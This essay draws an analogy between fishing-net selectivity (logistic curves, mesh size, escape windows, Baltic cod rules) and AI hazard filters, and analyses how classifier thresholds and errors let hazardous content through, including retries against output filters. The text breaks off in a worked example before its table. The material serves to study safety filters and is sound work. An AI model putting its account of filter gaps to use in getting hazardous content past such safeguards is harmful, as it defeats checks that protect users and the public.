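# Fishing-net selectivity as a model for AI hazard filters, and what such filters let through

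## How does a net sort fish by size, and what does a hazard filter do?

Gear selectivity is the part of fishery science that studies which fish a net keeps. This depends mostly on size. Small fish slip out through the meshes, large fish cannot, and fish of intermediate length may or may not escape. Fishery scientists describe this with a curve that shows the probability that the net keeps a fish of a given length.

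A hazard filter sorts text and other content by danger. It scores each piece and blocks or removes whatever scores above a chosen threshold. AI developers run these filters on a model's training data, on the requests people send to the finished model, and on its answers. The worry is that a filter will let through harmful content, such as working instructions for something dangerous, or enough background knowledge that a capable reader doesn't need the instructions.

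Fishing nets and AI hazard filters both sort a large mixed stream, and both let through some of what they are meant to catch. Fishery scientists have measured this at sea for decades and have settled mathematics for it. Nobody appears to have fitted that mathematics to a hazard filter, so any conclusion about filters drawn from nets rests on analogy and has to be checked against what researchers have measured on the filters themselves.

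### The trawl, and why it has holes

A trawl is a net that one or more vessels tow through the water. It ends in a closed bag, the codend, where the catch collects. In the standard handbook, *Manual of Methods of Measuring the Selectivity of Towed Fishing Gears*, Wileman, Ferro and colleagues (1996) say that most of the sorting happens in the codend. They base this on observations, by divers and from towed underwater vehicles, of large numbers of fish escaping there. Norway lobster are a known exception, since many leave through the main body of the net.

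The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1241* (2019), which sets the technical rules for fishing in EU waters, defines the mesh size of knotted netting as the longest distance between two opposite knots when the mesh is fully extended. This distance is measured on deck with the netting pulled taut. Under water, the mesh has the same four sides but usually a different shape.

Managers want small fish to escape so that they can grow. Where a fleet fishes a stock heavily and juveniles make up much of the catch, each young fish that escapes may be caught later at a heavier weight, and may have spawned by then. One stated aim of the EU rules is to protect juveniles, and the rules set minimum fish sizes to support it. In most of the North Sea, the minimum is 35 cm for cod and 30 cm for haddock, and the baseline mesh size for towed gear is 120 mm.

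Wileman and colleagues note several limits to this reasoning. It works only if the fish survive passing through the mesh. Experiments that held escaped fish in underwater cages found that survival can be high for cod-like species of the north-east Atlantic, but they still recommend measuring it wherever possible. A mesh can also be too large. Beyond a certain size, the extra fish that escape die of natural causes before anyone catches them, and a calculation for North Sea whiting put the best mesh at about 110 mm. Fish that escape and grow large also eat other fish, including the young of their own species, which reduces the expected gain. A manager therefore wants a particular pattern of escape and needs a way to describe it.

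### The selection curve

The selection curve, written r(l), is the probability that the gear keeps a fish of length l, given that the fish entered the gear. It therefore excludes fish that swam over the net or fled from the noise of the boat.

The commonest formula for the curve is the logistic:

r(l) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·l)))

Scientists estimate the parameters a and b from catches. The parameter b sets how steeply the curve rises, and it must be positive for longer fish to be more likely to stay in the net. The parameter a is negative, and together with b it sets the lengths at which the curve rises. Neither parameter means much to a fisher, so scientists usually convert them into two lengths.

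The first is L50, the length at which half the fish stay and half escape. To find it, take the odds of staying, r/(1 − r), which for this formula equal exp(a + b·l). At L50 the odds are even, so a + b·L50 = 0, and

L50 = −a / b

The other is the selection range, the length at which the net keeps 75% of the fish minus the length at which it keeps 25%. At 75% the odds are 3 to 1, so a + b·l = ln 3. At 25% they are 1 to 3, so a + b·l = −ln 3. Subtracting one from the other gives

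selection range = 2 ln 3 / b ≈ 2.197 / b

A small selection range means sharp sorting.

Suppose a hypothetical net has an L50 of 30 cm and a selection range of 5 cm. Then b is 2.197/5, or about 0.44 per centimetre, and a is about −13.2. The net keeps a little over 1% of the 20 cm fish that enter, 10% of the 25 cm fish and 90% of the 35 cm fish. Each increase in length of one selection range multiplies the odds that the net keeps a fish by exactly nine, so the odds rise from 1 to 1 at 30 cm to 9 to 1 at 35 cm and 81 to 1 at 40 cm. The net therefore still loses about one in eighty of the 40 cm fish.

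If the selection range doubles to 10 cm and L50 stays the same, the net still keeps half of the 30 cm fish, but it now keeps a quarter of the fish at 25 cm and loses a quarter at 35 cm. Fishery scientists report both figures because nets with the same L50 can have different selection ranges. Fishwell's *Selectivity* (2021), an Australian explainer, gives a real curve with a similar L50. Off Lakes Entrance, a Danish seine, which is a towed net much like a trawl, keeps about half of the 30 cm tiger flathead that encounter it.

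No net has a range of zero, the seemingly ideal "knife-edge" that would free every fish below a certain length and catch every fish above it. Wileman and colleagues give the example of one haul for Baltic cod with a 123 mm codend. Most fish under 30 cm escaped, none over 53 cm did, and between those lengths the chance of being caught rose gradually. The rise is gradual partly because fish are measured by length, while their girth determines whether they fit through a mesh. Length is far easier to measure, but its relation to girth shifts with the season, the fishing ground and how well the fish has been feeding. The rest of the variation comes from the fish and the netting, including how tired the fish is when it reaches the mesh.

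A sharper curve is not always better for the stock, either. Steepening it around the same L50 protects small fish more but larger fish less, which is a problem if breeding fish are already scarce. The catch also depends on fewer year classes (groups of fish born in the same year), so it varies more from year to year.

Fishery scientists treat the logistic curve as a convenient approximation. It is symmetrical about L50, but the selectivity of real gear may not be. The handbook offers alternatives with a long tail on the right, for gear that lets some very large fish escape, or on the left, for gear that retains some very small ones. The Richards curve adds a third parameter that allows either, so an analyst can test whether the symmetrical curve is good enough. Russell Millar, the statistician among the handbook's editors, found that none of its standard formulas described the catches of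 scallop dredges, so he required only that the curve never go down. A logistic curve may not fit data from other fields either.

### From mesh size to L50

Managers control which fish a net retains mainly by changing its mesh size. The selection factor, which is L50 divided by mesh size in the same unit, relates mesh size to the curve. For Baltic cod, Wileman and colleagues give an L50 of 31.8 cm with a 107 mm codend and 37.5 cm with a 123 mm one, so the selection factors are 2.97 and 3.05. With a factor of about 3, half the cod that are three times as long as the mesh escape through it.

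If the factor held everywhere, regulators could set a mesh by simple multiplication. At a factor of 3, the North Sea's 120 mm baseline gives an L50 of 36 cm for cod, close to the legal minimum of 35 cm. This is only a rough check, because the factor comes from the Baltic and from different boats. If regulators set the minimum size near L50, many undersized fish stay in the net, but if they set it lower, at the length of 25% retention, crews see many saleable fish escape, and the handbook warns that they then have a strong incentive to alter the gear.

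The selection factor is not constant everywhere. Early experiments suggested a constant for each species and gear, but later trials with cod-like fish found that it rises with mesh size, as it does very slightly in the two Baltic figures. It can also fall. *Size Selectivity of Square-Mesh Codends in Stownet for Coilia mystus* reports trials of four mesh sizes in the South China Sea, focusing on a small anchovy. L50 in millimetres closely followed a straight line, 0.757 times the mesh size plus 86.9. Because the constant term is large, the selection factor drops from about 4.2 at a 25 mm mesh to 2.9 at 40 mm. The study recommends a mesh of about 44 mm, somewhat larger than any it tried, because the line predicts that L50 would then match the minimum landing length of 120 mm. Across all species in these trials, the share of the catch that escaped, by weight, rose from 28% with the 25 mm mesh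 to 55% with the 40 mm mesh.

### A net that lets the largest go

Some nets, such as gillnets, have a bell-shaped selection curve instead of an S-shaped one. A gillnet is a single sheet of netting that hangs upright in the water from floats, with weights along the bottom. A fish of the right size pushes its head through a mesh, cannot go further, and the twine catches behind its gill covers when it tries to back out. A smaller fish passes straight through. A much larger one cannot get its head in far enough to stick, and since there is no bag behind the netting, it turns away. The curve therefore rises to a peak and then falls as fish size increases.

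FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency, bases its account of gillnets on a principle that the Russian scientist Baranov stated in 1948. The probability of capture depends on the size of the fish relative to the size of the mesh, so it stays the same if both double. If the curve of capture probability against fish length is bell-shaped, doubling the mesh therefore doubles both the length at which the net catches best and the width of the curve. FAO calls the principle a convenient simplification, and not all catches fit it. Some larger fish are caught by the jaw instead of the gills, which can add a second peak to the curve, as in catches of cod off Greenland. Others get tangled in the net at almost any size.

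A hazard filter with a gillnet's selectivity curve would block moderately dangerous material but let the most dangerous through. We can assume that a filter that stops moderately dangerous items will also stop very dangerous ones only if its curve resembles a trawl's.

### The hazard filter

A hazard filter uses a classifier, which is a program trained or instructed to sort things into categories, to score an item such as a web page, a scientific paper, a user's question or a model's answer. If the score is above a threshold, the filter blocks or removes the item. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists several kinds of classifier: language models that follow a written instruction to classify, classifiers trained for the purpose, and simple linear probes.

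Google's *Safety and content filters*, the documentation for its Gemini models' filters, gives an example of a response that scored 0.95 out of 1 for the probability of dangerous content and 0.11 for the probability of hate speech. The filter blocked it for dangerous content. Customers choose the threshold, with settings that range from blocking only content with a high probability of harm to blocking content with a low, medium or high probability.

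Filter scores measure different things, even among Google's own products. The filter in that example rates how severe the content would be as well as how likely it is to be unsafe, and by default it uses both scores. The filter described in Google's *Safety settings*, a guide to another of the company's interfaces for Gemini, uses only probability. The guide explains that "The robot punched me" might be more likely to count as unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though a reader might find the second more severe. A filter of this kind can pass severe content because the classifier was unsure that it was unsafe. Some other tools' scores are not probabilities. Microsoft's *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API* cautions against reading the scores from OpenAI's moderation tool as probabilities, although they also run from 0 to 1.

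At a given threshold, a filter's recall is the share of hazardous items that it catches, and its precision is the share of caught items that are actually hazardous. In an example from Google's machine-learning course, a model classifies 100 tumours, nine of which are malignant. It flags two as malignant and is right about one, so its precision is one half and its recall is one ninth, or 11%. Yet it classifies 91 of the 100 tumours correctly, because most are benign and it flags very few. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide when the hazard is rare.

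Raising the threshold lowers recall or leaves it unchanged, according to Google's exercises for the course. It will probably increase precision, since fewer harmless items get caught, but this isn't guaranteed.

Precision, unlike recall, also depends on how common hazardous documents are in the set. Suppose 100 documents in a set of 10,000 are hazardous, and a filter removes 150, of which 90 are hazardous and 60 harmless. Recall is 90% and precision is 60%. In a cleaner set, with only 10 hazardous documents in 10,000, the same filter will remove about nine of them along with roughly 60 harmless ones. Recall is still 90%, but precision drops to about 13%. Like precision, the share of a catch that a crew throws back depends on what is there to be caught, in this case the fish on the fishing ground that day, which is why Wileman and colleagues prefer selection curves.

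Developers put hazard filters in two places. The first is before training, when they remove documents so that the model never learns from them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, describes this as effective against some unwanted capabilities, and more so for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. It lists several difficulties, including cost, filtering errors, damage to data quality and the many languages of the internet. Whether a text is harmful also often depends on context. The second place is around the finished model, where filters check what users send in and what the model sends back. The report rates this as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though it requires extra computing and some attacks get past it.

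When a document gets past a training filter, it becomes part of the model's training data and every later user may draw on it, whereas an answer that gets past an output filter reaches only one user. But that user can try again as often as the operator allows, while documents in a training set don't change in response to the filter.

### What counts as an escape

In this comparison, the catch is what the filter blocks, and the fish that escape are what it lets through. Raising the filter's threshold is like widening the net's mesh, because both let more through.

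| Outcome | Trawl | Hazard filter |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, as intended | A fish of legal size | A hazardous item |
| Caught by mistake | An undersized fish | A harmless item (a false alarm) |
| Let through, as intended | An undersized fish | An item rated below the threshold |
| Let through by mistake | A fish of legal size | A hazardous item (a miss) |

Although the rows correspond, an escape can do much more harm with a hazard filter than with a net. The holes in a trawl are there to let fish out, so a manager who sees young cod leaving the codend knows the rule is working. If a large cod also gets out, it costs the crew a little money, and they may catch it next year. Most of what passes a hazard filter is harmless and should pass, but the filter exists to stop items that should never get through, and a single one may do more damage than any number of false alarms.

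The third and fourth rows of the table distinguish a miss from sub-threshold passage. A miss is an item that the filter should have caught but passes because the classifier scored it too low. Sub-threshold passage is material that the filter passes as designed, because it is correctly rated below the line. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* describes a filter that sorts violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm content into four levels of severity (safe, low, medium and high) and by default blocks medium and high. This filter works as designed when it passes a mildly violent text rated "low", but it would also pass a gravely violent text that the classifier wrongly rated "low", which would be a miss.

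Misses and sub-threshold passage look alike from outside, because in both cases the item scored below the threshold and reached the reader. To tell them apart, someone has to judge what the score should have been, and experts can disagree about that because harmfulness depends on context. Reducing misses requires a better classifier, whereas sub-threshold passage is a matter of policy and can be reduced by moving the threshold. In Microsoft's content moderation for Windows, for example, text that the classifier rates at severity level 2 reaches the user under the default setting but is blocked under the stricter one.

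Recall is the share of items judged hazardous that a filter catches. It leaves out mildly hazardous text that belongs below the threshold, so a filter could reach 100% recall and still pass a great deal of that text every day.

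## What besides mesh size decides which fish escape?

Turkish rules allow Black Sea trawlers to use a codend of 40 mm diamond mesh and set a minimum size of 13 cm for red mullet. At least five sets of trials have measured L50 for red mullet with that mesh. *Comparative Analysis of Various Trawl Codend Selectivity for Red Mullet* (Moussa, Cilbiz and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier results along with its own, and they range from about 8.5 cm to 13.2 cm. The highest L50 is almost exactly the legal minimum, but a codend with the lowest keeps half of the mullet that are only two thirds of the legal length. The codends had the same nominal mesh size but differed in material and rigging, and the crews towed them on different grounds.

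### The part of the fish that sticks

Girth decides whether a fish fits through a mesh, but it varies along the body. Tokaç and Herrmann (2018), in *The influence of mesh size and shape on the size selection of European hake*, looked for the cross-section that determines whether a hake fits. They measured 74 fish, from 15 to 66 cm long, at three places along the body. Then they lowered each fish head first into 478 stiff nylon templates cut to different mesh sizes and shapes, noting whether it went through. A computer model that used only the widest bony part of the head matched the result in 97.7% of the 35,372 trials.

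A hake is thickest at the belly, but the belly can be squeezed until it is smaller than the skull, so the head determines whether the fish fits through the mesh. Earlier work with the same method, FISHSELECT, found the same for cod and haddock. A hake with a full stomach may therefore escape as easily as a lean one of the same length, but a broader head makes escape harder.

Which fish escape depends much more on species than on differences between individuals. Polet (2000), in *Codend and whole trawl selectivity of a shrimp beam trawl*, towed a shrimp net with a 22 mm mesh off the Belgian and Dutch coasts. L50 was 7.9 cm for sole and 4.5 cm for dab, though both are flatfish. No plaice escaped through the codend, even those as short as 5 cm. A single mesh size therefore produces a different L50 for every species in a mixed catch.

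### How far the mesh opens

Inspectors measure a mesh pulled taut, but a fish meets it under tow. A diamond mesh has four equal sides, and its mesh size m is the length of two of them laid end to end. If the sides meet at an angle θ at the front and back corners, then, ignoring the thickness of the twine,

width of the hole = m × sin(θ/2)

length of the hole = m × cos(θ/2)

The hole in a 50 mm mesh changes shape with the opening angle. At 90°, it is 35 mm wide and 35 mm long. At 40°, it is 17 mm wide and 47 mm long, and at 20° it is a slit less than 9 mm wide.

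Diamond meshes usually open only to small angles at sea. Sala, Herrmann and colleagues (2016) explain in *Effect of Codend Circumference on the Size Selection of Square-Mesh Codends* that water drags on the catch at the back of the codend, which stretches the netting lengthwise and pulls most of the diamonds nearly shut. Only a few rows just ahead of the catch stay open wide enough for round-bodied fish, but flatfish can still slip through a narrow slit if it is long enough.

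Tokaç and Herrmann estimated this effect by testing whether 5,000 simulated hake could pass through simulated meshes. For a 50 mm diamond mesh, L50 rose from 9.4 cm at an opening angle of 20° to 15.8 cm at 40°. Increasing the mesh size from 40 mm to 50 mm had a smaller effect, raising L50 by 1.6 cm at 20° and 3 cm at 40°. Even the highest of these L50 values is well below the 20 cm minimum size for hake in the Mediterranean, where 50 mm diamond mesh is legal.

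Nobody measured the mesh angles in the codends that supplied the real L50 values. Tokaç and Herrmann chose a range of 20° to 40° for their simulation because it reproduced most of those values, so the agreement shows that narrow meshes could explain the results but does not prove that they do. Estimates for other species range from 15° to 75°. Tokaç and Herrmann suggest that the angles for hake are low because hake cannot adjust to the falling pressure as the net comes up and soon lose their balance. They would then have to escape while the trawl is still on the seabed, when the netting is tightest.

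### Turning the netting

Diamond meshes close under load, and one remedy is to hang the netting differently. Turning it by 45° gives square meshes, with two sides running along the tow and two across it. The sides running across carry no tension, so the mesh stays open and a fish can even push them outwards. Netting turned by 90°, known as T90, keeps its diamond shape but opens more when pulled, and a net maker can cut it from ordinary material.

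Earlier trials in the Adriatic compared diamond and square meshes in two codends with the same measured mesh size, 42.8 mm. The L50 for hake was 7.6 cm with diamond mesh and 13.0 cm with square mesh. In July 2020, Moussa and colleagues compared four codends over 31 hauls in the western Black Sea, for red mullet and whiting, which both have a minimum legal size of 13 cm. The table gives each codend's L50 and the share of legal-sized fish it kept.

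| Codend | Red mullet: L50 | Red mullet: legal-sized fish kept | Whiting: L50 | Whiting: legal-sized fish kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mm diamond | 8.6 cm | 92% | 10.1 cm | 93% |
| 40 mm square | 12.0 cm | 83% | 15.6 cm | 19% |
| 40 mm turned (T90) | 11.5 cm | 100% | 15.5 cm | 15% |
| 44 mm diamond | 13.2 cm | 54% | 13.6 cm | 52% |

For whiting, re-hanging the same mesh raised L50 by more than 5 cm, while making the diamond mesh 4 mm larger raised it by 3.5 cm. For mullet, the larger diamond mesh raised L50 more than re-hanging did. The open meshes also sorted fish more sharply by length. The selection range for whiting fell from about 3 cm with the 40 mm diamond meshes to 1.5 cm with square mesh and 1.1 cm with turned mesh.

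Moussa and colleagues recommend trying the square-mesh codend in selected areas because, they say, it frees small fish and keeps marketable ones. That is reasonable for mullet, but a crew that depended on whiting would lose four of every five legal fish. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of mesh shape, because the square-mesh codend had half as many meshes around it as the 40 mm diamond one, and that alone can change what escapes.

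### More meshes round the bag, and more fish in it

The water and the catch largely determine how wide a codend spreads. If a net maker puts more meshes around the same circumference, each mesh has less room to open. A skipper can therefore lower L50 by fitting a codend with more meshes around it, even if the mesh size stays the same.

Researchers had known this about diamond mesh for years, and Sala and colleagues tested whether it holds for square mesh. They towed three codends of 41 mm square mesh in the Adriatic, with 107, 143 and 213 meshes around. For red mullet the results fitted a straight line:

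L50 in cm = 15.58 − 0.024 × number of meshes around the codend

That gives an L50 of 13.0 cm with 107 meshes and 10.5 cm with 213. The minimum landing size for mullet there was 11 cm, so the extra meshes lowered L50 from above the limit to below it. The two small flatfish in the trials, scaldfish and solenette, showed no effect. The mullet result is based on few fish, only 111 for the 213-mesh codend, but it agrees with the geometry and the diamond-mesh trials.

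The catch itself also changes the net. Polet recorded conditions on 59 hauls for brown shrimp, including a score from 0 to 10 for how badly seaweed and hydroids (small, thread-like colonies of sea animals) had clogged the meshes. Three variables explained 70% of the variation in L50:

L50 in mm = 40.6 − 3.68 × clogging − 1.44 × catch volume + 0.11 × sea state

A clogging score of 3 thus lowers an L50 of about 40 mm by 11 mm. Each point of clogging also widened the selection range by about 3.5 mm, so a clogged net kept smaller shrimps and sorted them less sharply. Bulky catches lowered L50 too, probably because shrimps stuck among crabs and starfish never reached the netting. Rough seas raised L50 a little, perhaps because the heaving of the boat opens and closes the meshes. The clogging scores were estimates by eye, though the same person made them all.

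The effect of a heavy catch depends on the codend. In diamond mesh, more weight usually closes the meshes further. Sala and colleagues found no effect of catch weight on which red mullet escaped from their square-mesh codends that was worth including in the model, but their hauls weighed less than 30 kg, and a commercial haul of cod can weigh several tonnes.

### Escape windows and the fish that never meet them

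Instead of re-hanging the whole codend, a net maker can sew in an escape window, usually a panel of square mesh. It is cheap, it fits an existing trawl, and in principle a regulator can adjust it later by changing the mesh in the panel alone. But a fish has to reach it. Let C be the contact probability, the share of fish that meet the window in a way that gives them a chance to leave through it. If the window lies ahead of the codend, then for fish of a given length

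retention = r_codend × (1 − C + C × r_window)

Here r_window is the probability that a fish stays in the net after meeting the window, and r_codend is the probability that the codend keeps a fish that reaches it. The bracket adds the share of fish that never meet the window, 1 − C, to the part of the share C that meet it and stay in the net. Both groups then reach the codend.

Suppose the codend keeps 90% of fish of some length, the window keeps only 20% of those that meet it, and 30% meet it. Retention is then

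0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.9 × 0.76 = 0.684

The window lowers retention from 90% to about 68%. Giving it a bigger mesh would lower retention only a little more. Even if every fish that met the window escaped, retention would still be 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, because 70% of fish swim past the window. Doubling the contact probability to 60% without changing the mesh would lower retention to about 47%.

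The formula assumes that C is the same for fish of every length and that a fish which has passed the window behaves in the codend like any other. Moussa and colleagues tried a contact model of this type on ordinary codends without a window, using the form 1 − C + C × r, where r is a logistic curve and C is the share of fish that make proper contact with the codend meshes. It was not the best-fitting model for any of their eight combinations of species and codend. For whiting, a mixture of three logistic curves fitted best every time, which suggests that different fish in the same codend met quite different conditions. C can't be worked out from the shape of the fish either. As Tokaç and Herrmann point out, FISHSELECT can predict which hake would fit through a window if they reached it, but not how many will reach it.

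Even when fish reach a window, it adds little if its mesh is too small. Özdemir, Erdem and Erdem (2012), in *The Determination of Size Selection of Whiting*, put square-mesh windows into the front of the top panel of a 40 mm diamond codend in the Black Sea. Without a window, L50 for whiting was 12.6 cm. A window with 36 mm mesh raised it to 12.7 cm, and one with 40 mm mesh raised it to 13.6 cm. With only six hauls across the three nets, the size of the gain is uncertain.

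### The Baltic cod window

The longest experience with escape windows comes from the Baltic Sea, where the first documented trials took place more than a century ago. *The Baltic Cod Trawl Fishery* (Valentinsson, Ringdahl and colleagues, 2019) traces how the design changed. The first windows the rules allowed, in the 1990s, were pairs of panels in the sides of the codend. Later trials showed that a window sorted cod better at the very end of the codend, and better still as a single panel in the top. The result was the BACOMA window, named after the research project behind it. Moving the window to the end of the codend looks like a way to raise C in the formula, since every fish that stays in the net ends up there.

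The gain in trials was large. *Escape windows to improve the size selectivity in the Baltic cod trawl fishery* (Madsen and colleagues, 2002) compared three ordinary diamond codends (meshes of 105 to 140 mm) with three that had a window in the upper panel (window meshes of 110 to 135 mm). L50 for cod was 28 to 46 cm in the ordinary codends and 41 to 53 cm in those with windows.

Regulators then changed the rules repeatedly.

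| From | Codends allowed for cod | Minimum size of cod |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1995 | 105 mm diamond | 33 cm |
| 1995 | 120 mm diamond, or 105 mm with side windows | 35 cm |
| 2002 | 130 mm diamond, or 105 mm with a 120 mm BACOMA window | 35 cm |
| 2003 | 105 mm with a 110 mm BACOMA window | 38 cm |
| 2006 | As in 2003, or 110 mm turned mesh | 38 cm |
| 2010 | 120 mm for both the window and the turned mesh, and a longer window | 38 cm |
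| 2015 | Unchanged | 35 cm |
| 2018 | As before, or a new 115 mm turned-mesh codend | 35 cm |

The 2002 step failed within about a year. It raised L50 by around 10 cm for crews that used the new window, while the minimum size stayed at 35 cm. According to *The BACOMA cod-end*, a history of the regulations, the net kept only cod much longer than the legal minimum, and the stock had few fish that big. Most crews soon either tampered with the window or changed to the 130 mm diamond codend, which was legal and let fewer cod escape despite its larger nominal mesh. Crews discarded more young cod, and in April 2003 the EU closed the fishery as an emergency measure. When it reopened, plain diamond codends were illegal and the window had a smaller mesh, which was meant to match a higher minimum size.

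In *Factors affecting rule compliance with mesh size regulations in the Baltic cod trawl fishery*, Suuronen, Tschernij and colleagues (2007) reviewed the measures in force since 1990 and concluded that they had not markedly changed the capture and discarding of young cod. Many crews manipulated their codends, both legally and illegally. Crews complied better with a design that raised L50 modestly and matched the minimum landing size. The industry would not accept large short-term losses, and Suuronen and colleagues expected fishers to get round any rule that was too ambitious. They advised regulators to tighten the rules gradually and involve fishers in the decisions.

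Crews can make an escape window less effective in many ways without changing its mesh, and EU law restricts some of them. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2187/2005* (2005) caps the number of open meshes in the upper and lower panels at 50 each and limits the codend buoy to 40 cm across. It also forbids a flapper, a flap of netting inside the trawl that stops fish from swimming back out, from overlapping the window. In its report *on the selectivity in trawl fisheries for cod in the Baltic Sea* (2008), the European Commission still warned that crews could use legal attachments to hold the meshes closed, including straps around the codend and the chafers that protect its underside.

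The same report put the window's L50 at 38 to 40 cm with the 110 mm mesh then in force, in line with the minimum size of 38 cm. But observers and fishers reported that the window worked fairly well only up to about two tonnes of catch per haul. Above that it sorted poorly, especially when most of the fish were cod near the minimum size. Turned mesh worked better with heavy catches, but it released cod less well when there were flatfish in the codend. The window was lengthened in 2010 to address the problem with large hauls, and an analysis of Danish data found that that year's changes helped reduce discards.

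The nominal L50 for Baltic cod rose by about 15 cm between the early 1990s and 2018, yet crews threw back a larger share of the eastern stock's catch in 2015–2017 than the long-term average. Valentinsson and colleagues offer several explanations. Nets may perform differently in commercial use than in trials, and observers have again reported trawls altered to keep smaller fish. The stock had also changed. Few cod were longer than 45 cm, and even a selective net takes many small fish when there is little else to catch. The 2015 cut in the minimum size may have made matters worse. Because the mesh stayed the same, the cut reopened part of the gap between what crews could sell and what the net kept. That same year, industry representatives asked for a return to the 105 mm codends of the early 1990s.

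### What becomes of the fish that get out

The L50 figures above treat every escaped fish as a fish saved. Suuronen (2005), in *Mortality of fish escaping trawl gears*, a review for FAO, argues that this needs checking species by species. If a share d of the escaped fish die from the experience, the share of all fish entering the net that the net kills is

deaths = r + (1 − r) × d

where r is retention. Suppose a new window cuts retention of undersized fish from 60% to 20%. If one escaped fish in ten dies, deaths fall from 64% to 28% of those that entered. If eight in ten die, deaths fall only from 92% to 84%, while the landed catch suggests a threefold improvement. Nobody sees the missing fish, so scientists who estimate the stock from catches will put the death rate too low and the benefit of the window too high.

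For many important species, Suuronen found too few survival estimates to judge how deaths after escape affect the stock. Few experiments had covered the full range of stress and injury under commercial conditions, and according to the FAO review, stock assessments seldom include these deaths. When Tokaç and Herrmann wrote in 2018, no one had yet studied how many hake survive an escape, and the hake they handled seemed more fragile than most other species.

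When a fish escapes can affect whether it survives. A fish that leaves late, as the crew heaves the net up, has already been through a drop in pressure that can injure it. For this reason, Noack (2011), in *Towing vs. Heaving*, a thesis on the BACOMA and turned-mesh codends, collected the cod that escaped during the tow separately from those that escaped during heaving. L50 doesn't capture this difference, because a cod that left unhurt on the seabed and one that left injured near the surface count equally as escapes. Suuronen suggests placing escape panels where fish can leave of their own accord, which should improve both survival and the number of escapes.

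### Selection over generations

A trawl that keeps large fish and releases small ones also affects which fish live to breed. Heino, Baulier and colleagues (2008) reason in *Evolution of growth in Gulf of St Lawrence cod?* that if the chance of capture rises with size, slow-growing fish face less risk, and slow growth should become more common if it is partly inherited. Fish that mature while still small would benefit similarly, since they can spawn before they are big enough for the net to hold.

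Eastern Baltic cod fit the prediction. *Genomic evidence for fisheries-induced evolution in Eastern Baltic cod* (Han, Brennan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that asymptotic length, the length a fish would approach if it kept growing indefinitely, fell by 48% between 1996 and 2019. *Centurial Variation in Size at Maturity of Eastern Baltic Cod* (Svedäng, Hornborg and Grimvall, 2024) reports that the median length at maturity has fallen from 40 cm to about 20 cm since the 1990s.

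It is harder to show that the fish have changed genetically. Fishing removes the large fish, so the survivors are smaller on average even if nothing heritable has changed. Cod also grow slowly when food or oxygen is short, and Valentinsson and colleagues list both shortages as possible causes in the eastern Baltic. Svedäng and colleagues conclude that size at maturity has followed growth conditions over the past century, which suggests that the nets are at most part of the explanation. Migration can also mislead researchers. In a 2013 study of Baltic perch, *Genetic and life-history changes associated with fisheries-induced population collapse*, Pukk, Kuparinen and colleagues point out that newcomers with different traits may replace a depleted population, and that most earlier work had overlooked this.

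Han and colleagues therefore searched the cod genome for variants associated with growth. They found outlier loci, places in the DNA that stand out from the rest, in cod from a stock that had been heavily fished for 25 years. This is stronger evidence than shrinking fish alone, because a poor food supply doesn't change a fish's genes during its lifetime. But it doesn't isolate fishing as the cause, because the Baltic changed in other ways over the same years, and those changes could also have favoured small cod.

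Earlier searches had mostly found little. *Detecting parallel polygenic adaptation to novel evolutionary pressure in wild populations* (2023) says that clear genomic evidence in cod had been "elusive", even though the fish themselves had changed rapidly. That study compared cod from the two sides of the Atlantic over seven to ten decades and found that gene variants had shifted in the same direction in both populations, by small amounts at many places in the genome. If growth depends on hundreds of genes, each needs to shift only slightly, and a search for a few large changes will find none. If so, the older results are compatible with the Baltic one.

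Studies of other species give some support. Sadler, Sävilammi and colleagues (2024), in *Size-selective harvesting drives genomic shifts in a harvested population*, removed laboratory zebrafish by size for five generations and found genomic shifts. Genetic diversity also fell in the control line, where they removed fish regardless of size, so a loss of diversity alone does not prove selection. *Recent Polygenic Adaptation in Heavily Fished Malawi Cichlids* (2026) found hundreds of outlier loci in a lake population that now matures at a much smaller size than it did fifty years ago. The study could not fully separate the effect of fishing from that of the lake, which is shallower and murkier than the one where the population's relatives live.

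It is not yet known whether such changes reverse in the Baltic when fishing stops. According to the 2023 cod study, many fished populations have shown some capacity to recover their old traits, and small shifts in many genes would make that easier because the old variants are still present. But fishing for eastern Baltic cod has been banned since 2019, and Svedäng and colleagues found the stock still in poor condition five years later. FiskerForum's *New selectivity requirements for Baltic trawl gears*, a trade-press report, describes rules for boats that now fish the Baltic for flatfish. Their nets must cut the accidental catch of cod by at least 55%, and one permitted design leaves out a section of the roof so that cod of any size can swim out.

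## Can a hazard filter be described by a selection curve?

Fishery scientists use the logistic curve because it fits their catches reasonably well. For a hazard filter, the same curve follows from a simple model of how a classifier makes mistakes.

Suppose each item has a true hazard h, with higher numbers for more dangerous material. The filter works from a score, which equals the true hazard plus an error e:

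score = h + e

The filter blocks the item if its score is above the threshold t, so it blocks whenever e is greater than t − h. Suppose also that the errors average zero and follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. Its scale s sets how large the errors usually are (their standard deviation is about 1.8 times s). The probability that such an error exceeds a number x is 1/(1 + exp(x/s)). Putting t − h in place of x gives

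P(blocked | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(h − t)/s))

This is the formula for the net, with hazard in place of length, b = 1/s and a = −t/s. The two summary figures carry over as well:

L50 = −a / b = t

selection range = 2 ln 3 / b = 2 ln 3 × s ≈ 2.197 × s

An item whose true hazard equals the threshold t has an even chance of getting through, so the operator sets L50 by choosing t. Moving the threshold shifts the curve along the hazard axis without changing its shape. The selection range depends only on s, the size of the classifier's errors, so making the curve steeper requires a classifier with smaller errors.

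Every filter has a knife-edge selection curve when we plot blocking against score, because it blocks everything that scores above t and nothing below. The curve is S-shaped only when we plot blocking against true hazard. It rises gradually entirely because items with the same hazard can get different scores, just as a net's curve rises gradually partly because fish of the same length can differ in girth.

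### A worked case

A hypothetical filter with s = 0.5 has a selection range of 1.1. It screens 1,000 items at hazard level 7, which the developer wants to keep out, and 100,000 milder items at level 5.

With the threshold at 6, the odds that the filter blocks a level-7 item are exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4 to 1. It blocks 88% of these items and passes the other 119. The odds are reversed at level 5, so the filter blocks about 11,900 items and passes 88,100. The table compares these results with what would happen if the developer lowered the threshold or halved the classifier's errors.

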